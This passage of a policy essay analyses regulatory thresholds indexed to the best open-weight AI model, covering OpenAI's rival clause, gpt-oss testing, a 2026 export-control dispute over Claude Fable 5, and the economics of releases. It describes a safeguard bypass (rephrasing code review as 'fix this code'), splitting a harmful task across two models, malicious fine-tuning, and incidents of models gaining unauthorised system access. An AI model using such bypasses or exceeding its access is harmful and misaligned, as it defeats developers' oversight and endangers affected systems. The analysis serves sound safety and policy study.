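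OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have released. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to stay stricter than those companies in this case, or to announce that their models affected the decision. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, with omissions where necessary. A rival's release could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards from the start, and the clause's strict conditions would apply only if OpenAI described this as an adjustment under the clause.

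### "More protective" than an open model

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent what it calls "a race to the bottom on safety". The promise works reasonably well if the rival hosts its own model. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI normally requires 80 for a High model, and a competitor offers a similar model with safeguards worth 50. If OpenAI met the other conditions, it could go down to just above 50. The competitor could then drop to 40 under a rule of its own, and so on, but each company's safeguards would at least limit how far the other's could fall.

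If the competitor publishes its weights, its model may still refuse dangerous requests when released, and those refusals might be worth 50 for an ordinary user. But a malicious user can train them away, so they are worth close to nothing against the people they are supposed to stop. OpenAI could then satisfy the condition with almost any safeguards on its hosted model, such as a few refusals and a record of who used it.

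Under OpenAI's framework, staff should estimate what an attacker could get out of a model, by fine-tuning it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. A rival's open model should score near zero if its safeguards are measured the same way. Scoring the open model as its developer released it, before anyone has tampered with it, could save the condition because the competitor's 50 would then count, but this would be a strange way to measure safeguards against malicious users.

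An open release also makes it easier for OpenAI to confirm rigorously that the clause applies, because it can download the model and test its abilities and how quickly its refusals can be removed. It can't test a closed model as thoroughly. The same tests make it easier for OpenAI to keep its safeguards above the other developer's level.

The remaining condition is that relaxing the safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. When the rival model is open, this is the only condition that does much to limit how far OpenAI can relax them. Whether it is met depends on whether the people who would misuse OpenAI's model could and would use the open one instead, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. The public notice would at least let outsiders dispute the judgement.

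### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI has also compared its own open model with existing ones when releasing it. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Under the Preparedness Framework, releasing a model's weights is a reason to test it again, and OpenAI tested the larger model both in its original form and after trying to make it dangerous.

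In its original form, gpt-oss-120b did not reach the test scores that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. OpenAI's researchers then modified the model as an attacker might, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to make it as capable as they could. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text.

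The altered model still did worse in both areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this training. OpenAI also asked outside experts to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, according to the model card, the technical document published with the release.

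The researchers then tested whether the release would add much to what people could already download by comparing the altered gpt-oss-120b with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, on biology. On most of the tests, at least one of the existing models came close. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. They write that the results as a whole contributed to the decision to release.

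The researchers had trained gpt-oss specifically for biology but tested the Chinese models as their developers had released them. With the same training, the Chinese models would probably have scored higher and the gap would have been smaller. However, OpenAI's framework treats the result of any such test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to draw them out.

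The main objection is that the baseline changes as developers release new models. DeepSeek published R1-0528 in late May, and Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in early May, neither would have been available for comparison, and the same model might have looked like a larger advance. OpenAI postponed the release twice that summer, the second time, it said, for more safety tests. The delay gave it stronger models to compare with, though there is no sign that it was waiting for competitors. After its release, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer. Williams and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that such comparisons can lead to "risk creep".

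The comparison with o3 is less open to this objection, because it supported a rating based on the tools of 2021, a baseline that no new open model could change. The finding that gpt-oss was below High was probably enough for the release by itself, since it meant that OpenAI did not need the safeguards required for a High model and did not have to invoke the clause about rivals.

The clause would probably stop OpenAI from publishing the weights of a model that reached High, even if a rival's open model was already more dangerous. The reasoning about existing open models would allow the release, because it would add little risk. But the clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI can easily do that when it hosts a model, but it would be almost impossible after publishing the weights, because users could strip out its safeguards as easily as the rival's.

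## The argument that controlling an available capability achieves nothing

The export rule, Commitment 6 of the EU Code and the company clauses about rivals all rest on much the same argument. If anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability, requiring a developer to guard or restrict a closed model that is no more capable will not prevent any harm, because people who want the capability will get it from the open model. The developer still pays to comply, and its legitimate customers still face the restrictions. Williams and colleagues criticise this argument, but accept that it seems reasonable for a company to ask why it should spend money on precautions that make the world no safer.

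The argument is stronger when the comparison is with an open model than with a rival's closed one. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the capability stays available. A rival can fix, restrict or withdraw a model that it hosts, so a company that relaxes its safeguards because of that model may have the most dangerous model on the market a month later.

Biologists sometimes reason in a similar way. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may think one more adds fairly little risk. This makes sense if the worry is theft, since a thief could steal a sample from another laboratory, but it makes much less sense if the worry is a leak, because each new laboratory adds another place the virus could escape from.

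For AI models, the conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

- **Availability:** anyone who would misuse the closed model can get the open one, and it is at least as good for their purpose.
- **Awareness:** they know that the open model can do what they want.
- **Switching:** they can change to it cheaply.
- **Combination:** they gain nothing from using both models together.
- **Scale:** the harm does not grow with the number of people who use such models or the number of places that run them.

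Williams and colleagues name awareness, switching and combination as conditions for deliberate misuse. They call the first two questionable and think the third is unlikely to hold.

Suppose the safeguards on a closed model turn away 100 people a year who would have used it to do serious harm. If 90 of them then get the same help from an open model, the safeguards still stop ten. A duty to maintain safeguards achieves nothing only if all 100 get that help. Stopping ten people might justify a large expense if the harm is an epidemic, but not if it is spam. Supporters of an open-indexed threshold therefore have to show that the duty prevents too little harm to be worth its cost, which depends on the kind of harm.

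### Theft of weights

The premises are closest to the truth for weight security. Anyone able to break into a leading AI company and copy its weights will know which models are free to download. Switching to one of those would take no extra money or effort, because they would have to run a stolen model on their own hardware too. The number of customers the closed model has doesn't matter either. A government or criminal gang that could download a better model for free would gain little from stealing a worse one.

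Companies also have a good reason to concentrate their security on the models that are still ahead of the best open-weight model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. That level should disrupt criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, but not attackers with greater resources. If a company can't yet keep those attackers away from its best model, it should probably not divide its security staff between that model and several that are weaker than the best open-weight model.

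This argument has some exceptions. A closed model that is worse overall than the best open-weight model may be better at the task a thief wants it for, such as biology. A thief could also study stolen weights to find ways round the safeguards on the hosted version, or on a stronger model from the same family. The company may also save little by leaving an old model unguarded if it keeps the model on the same servers as a new one.

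### Deliberate misuse

Most people who misuse AI open an account and ask for help rather than steal weights, and it is less certain that they know which open model is best. Williams and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, does not know which model is the most dangerous, and turns to a famous but less capable one. If its developer has relaxed its safeguards, the terrorist is more likely to succeed, even though a better open model was available. An open-indexed threshold might make this ignorance rarer, since somebody would have to identify the best open model to apply the rule.

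Switching is probably easy in most cases, but Williams and colleagues identify moving from a closed model to an open one as a possible exception. A large open model needs expensive hardware and some skill to set up. Companies that rent out access to open models remove much of this difficulty, though they can monitor what their customers do.

Skilled users seem to switch between models easily. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that many of the security professionals who signed a June 2026 open letter about Anthropic's models said they used other companies' models and open-source ones every day to look for software vulnerabilities. Professional criminals can presumably do the same. But this is weaker evidence about the novices whom developers worry about in biology, who may struggle to run an open model and to judge its advice.

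The combination premise is the least likely to hold. Williams and colleagues cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which shows how an attacker can split a harmful task between two models. A strong model with good safeguards does the parts that are difficult but look innocent, and a weaker model that rarely refuses does the parts that are easy but openly malicious. Together, the models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts much more often than either did alone.

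The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the method does not depend on them. It poses a limited problem for an open-indexed threshold. An exempt closed model is weaker overall than the best open one, so it will seldom be the strong partner. Removing its safeguards also changes little for the innocent-looking requests, which they would have done little to stop. The danger comes from a closed model that scores lower overall but is better at some harmful step. An attacker could use it for that step and the open model for everything else, and a threshold based on a general score would have exempted the closed model from the safeguards on that step.

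A developer can also notice attackers who use its hosted model. Anthropic, for example, keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. If a developer stopped monitoring an exempt model, it would no longer see the attackers who had stayed with that model out of habit or ignorance, and would have nothing to pass on to the police. Supporters of the argument tend to miss this benefit because they count only the attacks that a safeguard blocks.

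Misuse is therefore an intermediate case. The argument works fairly well for skilled attackers and for tasks at which the open model is clearly better, but badly for novices and for models with unusual strengths.

### Accidents and loss of control

A person who wants to misuse a model will look for another if the first one refuses. Someone who is harmed by accident was not seeking the harm, so the existence of a worse model elsewhere does not protect them.

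Some harms grow with the number of people who use a model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, help with suicide attempts, and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot seems to bring on or worsen a user's delusions. Suppose a popular chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice once in every million conversations, and a safeguard would reduce this to once in ten million. Over a billion conversations, the safeguard prevents 900 cases. It prevents just as many if a stronger open model is free to download, because the chatbot's users are still talking to the chatbot.

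The argument is at least as weak for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, a second could double the probability. More precisely, if each of *n* models has an independent chance *p*, the probability of at least one event is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

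With *p* at 1 per cent, the probability is 1 per cent for one model, 1.99 per cent for two and about 9.6 per cent for ten. An eleventh model adds another 0.9 of a percentage point, almost as much as the first did, so the models already in circulation hardly reduce the danger from the next one.

The models' chances of failure may not be independent. If two models share a flaw and would fail in the same circumstances, the second adds less risk. But Williams and colleagues also warn that escaped models could interact, for instance by exchanging code and strategies, which would make the total risk greater than the sum of the individual risks.

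Recent incidents at AI companies fit this reasoning. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the open models on the site did not make the break-in less serious. Anthropic later reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to a notice beside its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

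A closed model weaker than the best open one may well be too weak to be much of a danger, which would be a reason to exempt it. That reason would apply equally if no open model existed, and a fixed threshold can provide the exemption.

The EU Code draws roughly this line. Its open-model exemption relaxes security but not the safety measures in Commitment 5. The line is imperfect because security that prevents theft can also stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside server. A signatory that used the full exemption would lose some protection against loss of control as well as theft.

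OpenAI's clause about rivals is broader, applying to any danger the company tracks, including an AI system's ability to improve itself. A rival's recklessness is a poor reason to be less careful about self-improvement, and OpenAI should rarely be able to meet the clause's condition about overall risk in this case.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made the availability argument to the US government in June 2026, and officials rejected it. On 9 June the company had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

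Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round one of Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had asked to assess their paper, described the method in comments reported by iTnews. Fable refused to review some code for security issues, but agreed when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its answers into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several more steps, some of them done by hand. As in the work by Jones and his co-authors, the request to the well-guarded model looked innocent and the remaining work was done outside that model.

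*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the problem to the White House and then to the Treasury Secretary on 11 June. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple and that people could get the same results from other models. Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. That afternoon the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of American export controls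 against a particular frontier model.

In its statement that evening, Anthropic argued that the capability in the report was "widely available from other models", and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The security professionals agreed, writing in their open letter that Anthropic's most advanced models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses but "not uniquely good", as quoted by SC Media.

Anthropic's later tests supported the narrow claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do that too.

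For an open-indexed threshold, Kimi matters far more than the other seven models because it was the only one with open weights. The government could in principle have ordered the American companies to restrict their hosted models as well, which would have made those models' capabilities unavailable, but it could not have done the same with Kimi.

The tests also concerned only one technique, whereas the government had restricted whole models. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said that other models could produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a weakness is real, but that only Mythos 5 and an earlier preview could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits weaknesses better than any other model. An open-indexed threshold based on hacking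 ability would therefore have covered Mythos, and also Fable if officials had judged its ability without safeguards.

People can easily mistake parity on one task for parity in general. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter post, criticised a Wall Street Journal article for saying that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity. The article relied on a test of one kind of software flaw and on a Chinese company's description of its own product. The post pointed out that other tests suggested Mythos and an OpenAI cybersecurity model were well ahead.

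The government had another worry that the availability argument did not address. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a source who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. Such a group might copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the bypass. If this was the real concern, Kimi's ability to find the same few weaknesses made little difference.

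Four members of the House asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Liccardo, Obernolte, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whether the capability was unique to one model or also present in others, "including open weight models", and whether his department had tested them all by the same standard. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, said that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). The remarks reported from the hearing did not include a comparison with open models.

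The dispute ended with an agreement that did not settle the argument. Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, according to techpartner.news's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

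Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. If the availability argument is right, this did almost nothing to hinder attackers, who could get the same results from Kimi. The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had been able to find the same weaknesses.

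Anthropic has since given the argument a smaller role. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. One of the four criteria is "capability gain", or how far the bypass takes a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models. The others are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. A good open model would lower the score but would not automatically end the developer's responsibility, which it can do under an open-indexed threshold.

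### Fairness to closed developers

In their letter, the security professionals also called the controls a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders, iTnews reported, at a time when Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones.

Another objection is that a duty can push customers toward developers the law doesn't reach. Unlike the claim of futility, this can be right even if the duty does some good. Under a fixed threshold, an American company with a closed model pays for testing, security and filters, and loses customers whose harmless requests it refuses. A foreign developer that publishes its weights may be beyond the law's reach, and it can win those customers. If enough of them move to a model without working safeguards, the duty could leave more people exposed to accidents than before.

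An open-indexed threshold is only a partial remedy. It frees a company from duties on the closed models that open ones have overtaken, which are usually its older or cheaper products. The duties remain on its best models, which it can charge the most for and which the government is most likely to restrict, as it did with Fable and Mythos.

Some supporters of open models think open developers are the ones treated unfairly. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds are hardest on them. A company that hosts its model still controls it, so it can more easily comply with licences, export controls and liability laws. A developer that has published its weights no longer has that control, and once the model crosses the threshold, the developer may be liable for what strangers do with it.

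The two complaints are compatible because they concern different developers. The security professionals meant foreign developers beyond the reach of American law, while AI Frontiers meant mainly developers who have to obey the law. An American company that publishes its weights could face both problems. AI Frontiers was less convincing when it wrote, in August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Anthropic had not yet built a model that outperforms all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

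A government could also try to make competition fairer by banning foreign open models. Fortune (2026) reported that when the idea came up in Washington in July 2026, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it and shared an open letter in favour of open weights. Meta, Microsoft and the software company Replit had signed the letter, and OpenAI signed later. Michele Catasta, Replit's president and head of AI, said that Chinese models could help to keep prices down. A ban might protect American developers from some competition at home, but it would not make their safeguards more effective against criminals, who could keep the copies they already had.

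## When publishing a model to lift the threshold would pay

The availability argument leaves out that the best open-weight model is available because a developer chose to publish it. An open-indexed threshold gives every firm under the duty a stake in that choice. A firm might publish a model to end the duties on that model, or to end the duties on its other, closed models, which is a threshold-lifting release. Or it might publish nothing and hold a model back until another developer's release makes that model exempt.

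### Publishing a model to free it

Commitment 6 and the American export rule both exempt a model from their duties once its weights are public, which gives developers a reason to publish. Any rule that exempts open models creates the same incentive, even if its threshold is fixed.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, worked out when a firm would act on it. In their model, a regulator picks a minimum level of openness, θ, between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). A developer whose model is less open than θ pays a penalty, *p*. A second company adapts the model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. The developer is indifferent between staying closed and opening the model as far as θ when

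*p* = θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − *c*α₁).

Here α₀ is the model's performance at release and α₁ its performance after the second company has adapted it. The developer gives up its share of the revenue (δα₁) and pays to document and release the model (α₀), but gains reputation (εα₁) and saves on hosting (*c*α₁). It opens the model if the penalty is larger than the right-hand side.

A penalty large enough to make a developer open a weak model may therefore be far too small to make one open a strong model. If adaptation adds little and the other values stay the same, a model ten times as good requires a penalty ten times as large. Qiu and colleagues expect developers of the best models may pay the penalty as a business expense. If the penalty and the required openness are both too high, the developer keeps the model off the market.

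### How far a release can lift the threshold

In that model, opening one AI model has no regulatory benefit for any other. Under an open-indexed threshold, it can exempt others, but only closed models that are weaker than the published one and were not already exempt.

This limits what a firm can do for itself. Suppose its best model scores 90. To exempt that model from the duty, the firm would have to publish one that scores more than 90, and customers could then download something better than the product it was trying to protect. Unless somebody else publishes a stronger model, a firm's best model is either under the duty or free to download.

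The limit holds only if the rule has no margin. Because test scores are imprecise, regulators might apply the duty only to models that beat the best open one by, say, 20 points. A firm could then publish a model scoring 75 and exempt every model scoring below 95, including its own 90-point flagship. Commitment 6 contains no margin, but a provider that successfully argued for a generous reading of "inferior" could create one in practice.

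The limit also depends on the official measure matching what customers pay for. A firm could train a model specifically to do well on the tests, publish it with a score of 91, and so free from the rules a 90-point flagship that is better at real work. It would lose fewer customers to the published model than you would expect from the scores.

### The payoff condition

A release pays if

*kd* + *G* > *R*,

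where *k* is the number of the firm's own models that become exempt (including the published one), *d* is the cost of the duty per model, *G* is any other gain from openness, and *R* is the exclusive revenue that the firm loses. Exclusive revenue here means what a firm earns, after running costs, only because nobody else has the weights.

These figures are illustrative. The duty costs $20 million per model per year, and the open frontier is at 60. One firm has three closed models: a flagship that scores 90 and brings in $2 billion a year in exclusive revenue, an ageing model that scores 75 and brings in $15 million, and a small, fast model that scores 70 and brings in $60 million. For now, *G* is zero.

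| Action | Duty costs saved | Exclusive revenue lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the small model | $20m | $60m | −$40m |
| Publish the ageing model | $40m | $15m or more | +$25m at best |
| Publish the flagship | $60m | $2,000m or more | −$1,940m at best |
| Withdraw the ageing model and delete its weights | $20m | $15m | +$5m |

Publishing the flagship would cost the firm far more than it would save. With three models, publishing would pay only if the duty cost more than $667 million per model. If the duty cost $20 million per model, the firm would need more than 100 covered models.

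The ageing model does seem worth publishing, but only part of the gain comes from lifting the threshold. The model costs $20 million to protect and earns only $15 million, so the firm should stop selling it in any case. Under Commitment 6, deleting the weights ends the duty just as publishing them does, so the firm could gain $5 million by deletion alone. The other $20 million comes from lifting the threshold, which frees the small model.

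Even this $20 million is uncertain. A release exempts only closed models weaker than the one released, so some of the small model's customers will switch to free copies of the ageing one. If the firm loses more than $20 million a year in revenue this way, it would have done better to delete the ageing model. The release works best if customers choose the small model for its speed or price rather than its ability.

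When the threshold follows the best open-weight model, a firm has the most reason to publish a model if the duty has already made that model unprofitable to sell and the firm has a weaker model that would still sell well.

### Other gains from openness

Firms also publish models for reasons unrelated to any duty, and these make up *G*. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, point out that a developer can still charge for running a model after releasing its weights, as Alibaba does with its Qwen models. Others had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen by August 2026. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that people working on language models did more research after Meta released LLaMA. A firm can use this outside work to improve its own products. Habibi's theory predicts that firms with a large but not dominant share of the relevant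 applications are the most likely to publish. A small firm needs the immediate revenue from selling access, while a dominant one gains little from outsiders because it already does most of the work itself.

*G* is likely to matter most when a model is about to lose its customers. In Xu and colleagues' model, a developer supplies a company that builds products on its technology, and a rival developer arrives later. If keeping that customer would cost too much, the developer chooses full openness at once and charges a high fee until the customer leaves. (Openness in their model means sharing whatever makes the technology easier to adapt, which need not include the weights.)

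The savings from lifting the threshold only have to exceed the lost revenue that other gains from publishing don't cover. Suppose publishing a model would cost a firm $15 million in exclusive revenue and bring $10 million in other gains. Without the threshold, the firm would keep the model closed. If publishing would also save $20 million in compliance costs for a second model, that would more than cover the $5 million gap, and the firm would publish. The threshold mainly affects firms that were already close to publishing, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it caused any one release.

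### Why few models qualify

A release lifts the threshold only if the model is better than every open one, and firms rarely publish such models. Habibi compared major models on a benchmark with a 100-point scale. Developers were about 10 or 11 percentage points less likely to publish a new model for every ten points by which it beat the best open one. This is a correlation, and it predates most of the Chinese releases that now set the open frontier, but it fits the payoff condition, since a developer with a larger lead usually has more exclusive revenue to lose.

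A model that earns little is cheap to give away, but publishing it probably would not raise the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged the best models by an average of four months since January 2026, so a model old enough to earn only $15 million has probably been overtaken by an open one. In August 2025, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI published Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. The open-weight model Kimi K2 was already available, so Grok 2.5 would almost certainly not have raised an open-indexed threshold.

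With a short lag, a firm also has few models to free. The number of its closed models above the open frontier is roughly

open lag × rate at which the firm launches frontier models.

A firm that launches such a model every two months would have about two of them above the frontier at a time, plus any smaller versions that score highly enough. If the lag were a year, it would have about six.

The savings don't last long either. If another developer would have published an equally good model four months later, the firm saves only four months of duty on its small model, or $6.7 million rather than $20 million. It also loses less revenue, since the other developer's release would have taken some of it anyway, but preparing a release costs the same. If testing, documentation and legal review come to $5 million, the firm gains at most $1.7 million by lifting the threshold four months early, and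 would lose $1.7 million by lifting it two months early.

The $20 million figure may be too high. A firm that still has to guard its flagship keeps its security staff and secure servers, so exempting a smaller model on the same servers may save almost nothing. Firms save more on duties whose cost rises with customer use, such as monitoring.

This changes if the duty is really a ban, as the export rule's licence requirement would have been for most countries. A firm that is refused a licence can't get round the refusal by spending $20 million on compliance, so the duty costs it the business it can't do. Sales lost to an official order can also far exceed the cost of compliance. If an order like the one against Fable 5 took the illustrative flagship off the market for 18 days, the firm would lose about $99 million in sales.

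### Rivals get the benefit too

When a firm publishes the 75-point model, it also exempts every competitor's closed model that scores between 60 and 75. If five competitors have one such model each, together they save $100 million, while the publisher saves $20 million on its small model and bears the whole cost of publishing. The competitors can also cut their prices. A firm whose rivals have more models in that range than it does may prefer to leave the threshold low.

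If several firms could lift the threshold, each would rather that another did it. Suppose each of *n* firms has an ageing model that it would otherwise delete, and a release by any of them would free a smaller model at every firm. Publishing costs *k* = $5 million, and each firm saves *b* = $20 million if at least one of them publishes. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the firms decide at the same time and act alike, each publishes with just enough probability to leave the others indifferent between publishing and waiting. The probability that nobody publishes is then

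(*k*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The chance that no firm publishes is then about 6 per cent with two firms and 18 per cent with five. If publishing cost $15 million, it would be 56 per cent with two firms and 70 per cent with five. Free-riding is therefore unlikely to prevent a very cheap release, but likely to prevent one that costs nearly as much as each firm would save. In practice, firms can watch one another and publish later, so free-riding is more likely to delay a release than prevent it.

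A company that sells something else can avoid this problem. A chip maker profits when more people run models on their own hardware, and a cloud company profits when they rent its computers. Neither needs to own a closed model, so it may have no exclusive revenue to lose. Suppose a chip maker could train and publish a strong open model for $200 million, and expected $150 million in extra profit from chip sales. The extra profit alone would not justify the expense. But if five closed developers would each save $20 million from the higher threshold, they could jointly contribute the missing $50 million and still save money overall.

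The closed developers would want such a model to beat their minor products but not their flagships, for the same reason that they don't publish the flagships. A chip maker with no closed models would want the strongest open model it could afford, so it might get models published that their developers would otherwise have kept closed.

Companies of this kind already support open weights in public. Xu and colleagues note that cloud firms were among the signatories of the July 2026 open letter, which argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on one supplier. Those reasons would apply even if there were no threshold.

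### When the threshold counts training compute

If the rule compares capabilities, a firm can exempt its best model from the rule only by publishing a better one. It may be able to avoid this if the rule counts training operations instead.

Suppose the firm trained its ageing model, which scores 75, with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Its methods then improved, and it trained the 90-point flagship with only 3 × 10²⁶. A simple rule might exempt any closed model that took fewer operations than the best open one. By publishing the ageing model, the firm would raise the threshold to 5 × 10²⁶ and exempt the flagship, along with the small model if that also took fewer operations. On the earlier figures, it would give up $15 million to save $60 million, and keep the flagship's $2 billion.

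A sponsor could even waste computation deliberately by adding training operations that don't improve the model much, for example by continuing to train on the same data. This would suit a sponsor with spare chips.

The American export rule was harder to exploit because its threshold assumed efficient training. Only a firm whose secret training methods were much better than the published ones could have exempted its flagship model by publishing another model to raise the threshold.

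A firm in that position would have a reason to publish weights but keep its methods secret, because officials would use published methods to calculate the next threshold, which would come out lower. That incentive would be odd in a rule meant to protect the benefits of open release, since other researchers often learn more from how a developer trained a model than from the weights alone.

### Waiting for someone else to publish

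A firm that doesn't want to publish anything can delay a launch until an open model overtakes the one it has ready. Let *m* be the model's monthly profit before duty costs, *s* the one-off cost of the duty, *d* its monthly cost (rather than its yearly cost, as before), and *t* the number of months until the model becomes exempt. Waiting pays only if

*mt* < *s* + *dt*.

Delaying a flagship until it is exempt would hardly ever pay. At $2 billion a year, the illustrative flagship earns about $5.5 million a day, so avoiding a one-off duty that costs $20 million would justify a delay of less than four days. For an expected wait of four months to pay, the model would have to earn less than $5 million a month, or $60 million a year. The actual break-even figure is lower, because by the time the model is exempt, it has to compete with a better model that is free.

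If the duty has only a monthly cost, *t* cancels out. However long the wait, the firm should then delay only if the duty costs more each month than the model earns. Delay is therefore realistic mainly for minor models facing duties with a large upfront cost, such as expensive tests before launch.

The incentive also depends on when the duty begins. Under the Code of Practice that the AI Office published, security obligations apply during training, so a firm can't avoid them by finishing a model and delaying its release. It would have to delay the training, or at least the part that makes the model more capable than the best open-weight model.

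Waiting would have cost a firm much less under the export rule, which did not restrict remote use. The firm could have launched a model immediately, served foreign customers from data centres at home, and delayed only the transfer of the weights. Waiting for a better open model might have been the only legal way to install the closed model in a country for which officials would refuse a licence.

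A firm some way behind the leaders might avoid the duty permanently by keeping each new model just below the open frontier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a model of two firms whose capabilities may run ahead of a rising level of safety. While the firms are below that level, they race. Once they reach it, they can "pace", advancing only as fast as safety does. If they are above it, they either pause until safety catches up or keep racing. If the open frontier takes the place of the safety level, racing corresponds to training freely, pacing to staying just under the threshold, and pausing to delaying a launch.

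The comparison is loose, because firms above the line in that model risk a disaster, while firms above an open-indexed threshold only owe a duty. Pausing is therefore worth far more in that model. Pacing is plausible for a firm that competes on price, since it gains less from being ahead of the open frontier.

### Publishing the old model before launching the new one

The cheapest time for a firm to lift the threshold is probably when it replaces its flagship. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 80 and the firm's current flagship scores 90. The firm is about to launch a new flagship that scores 100 and a small model that scores 88. Most customers will then leave the old flagship, and its exclusive revenue will fall from $2 billion a year to perhaps $15 million.

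If the firm publishes the old flagship at that point, the threshold rises to 90, which exempts the new small model but not the new flagship. The firm gives up $15 million a year and saves $20 million, plus whatever it was spending to protect the old model. If it publishes a month too early, it could lose up to $167 million in sales.

The best time to publish the old flagship depends on the kind of duty. If the firm has to pay for testing before it launches the small model, it should publish the old flagship shortly beforehand. If the duty is a continuing one, such as weight security, the firm can launch the new models, let customers move over, and publish the old one a few weeks later. Either way, it gains nothing if another developer publishes a 90-point model first.

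Firms also publish old models after launching new ones for ordinary commercial reasons. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes xAI as regularly open-sourcing its previous generation once the newer one has stabilised. Such a release is weak evidence of threshold-lifting. It would be more suspicious if the published model was better than every existing open one and the firm was about to launch a smaller product that scored slightly lower.

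### Defensive publication in patent law

Patent law has long given firms a reason to publish research to raise a legal threshold. To get a patent, an inventor must show that the invention is new and not obvious compared with the "prior art", roughly everything the public already knows. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, pointed out that a firm can block a rival's patent by adding to the prior art. If one firm designs a computer chip 10 per cent faster than any existing chip, a competitor might prevent the patent by publishing a design that is 5 per cent faster. The first chip is still the fastest, but it may no longer be a large enough advance to patent.

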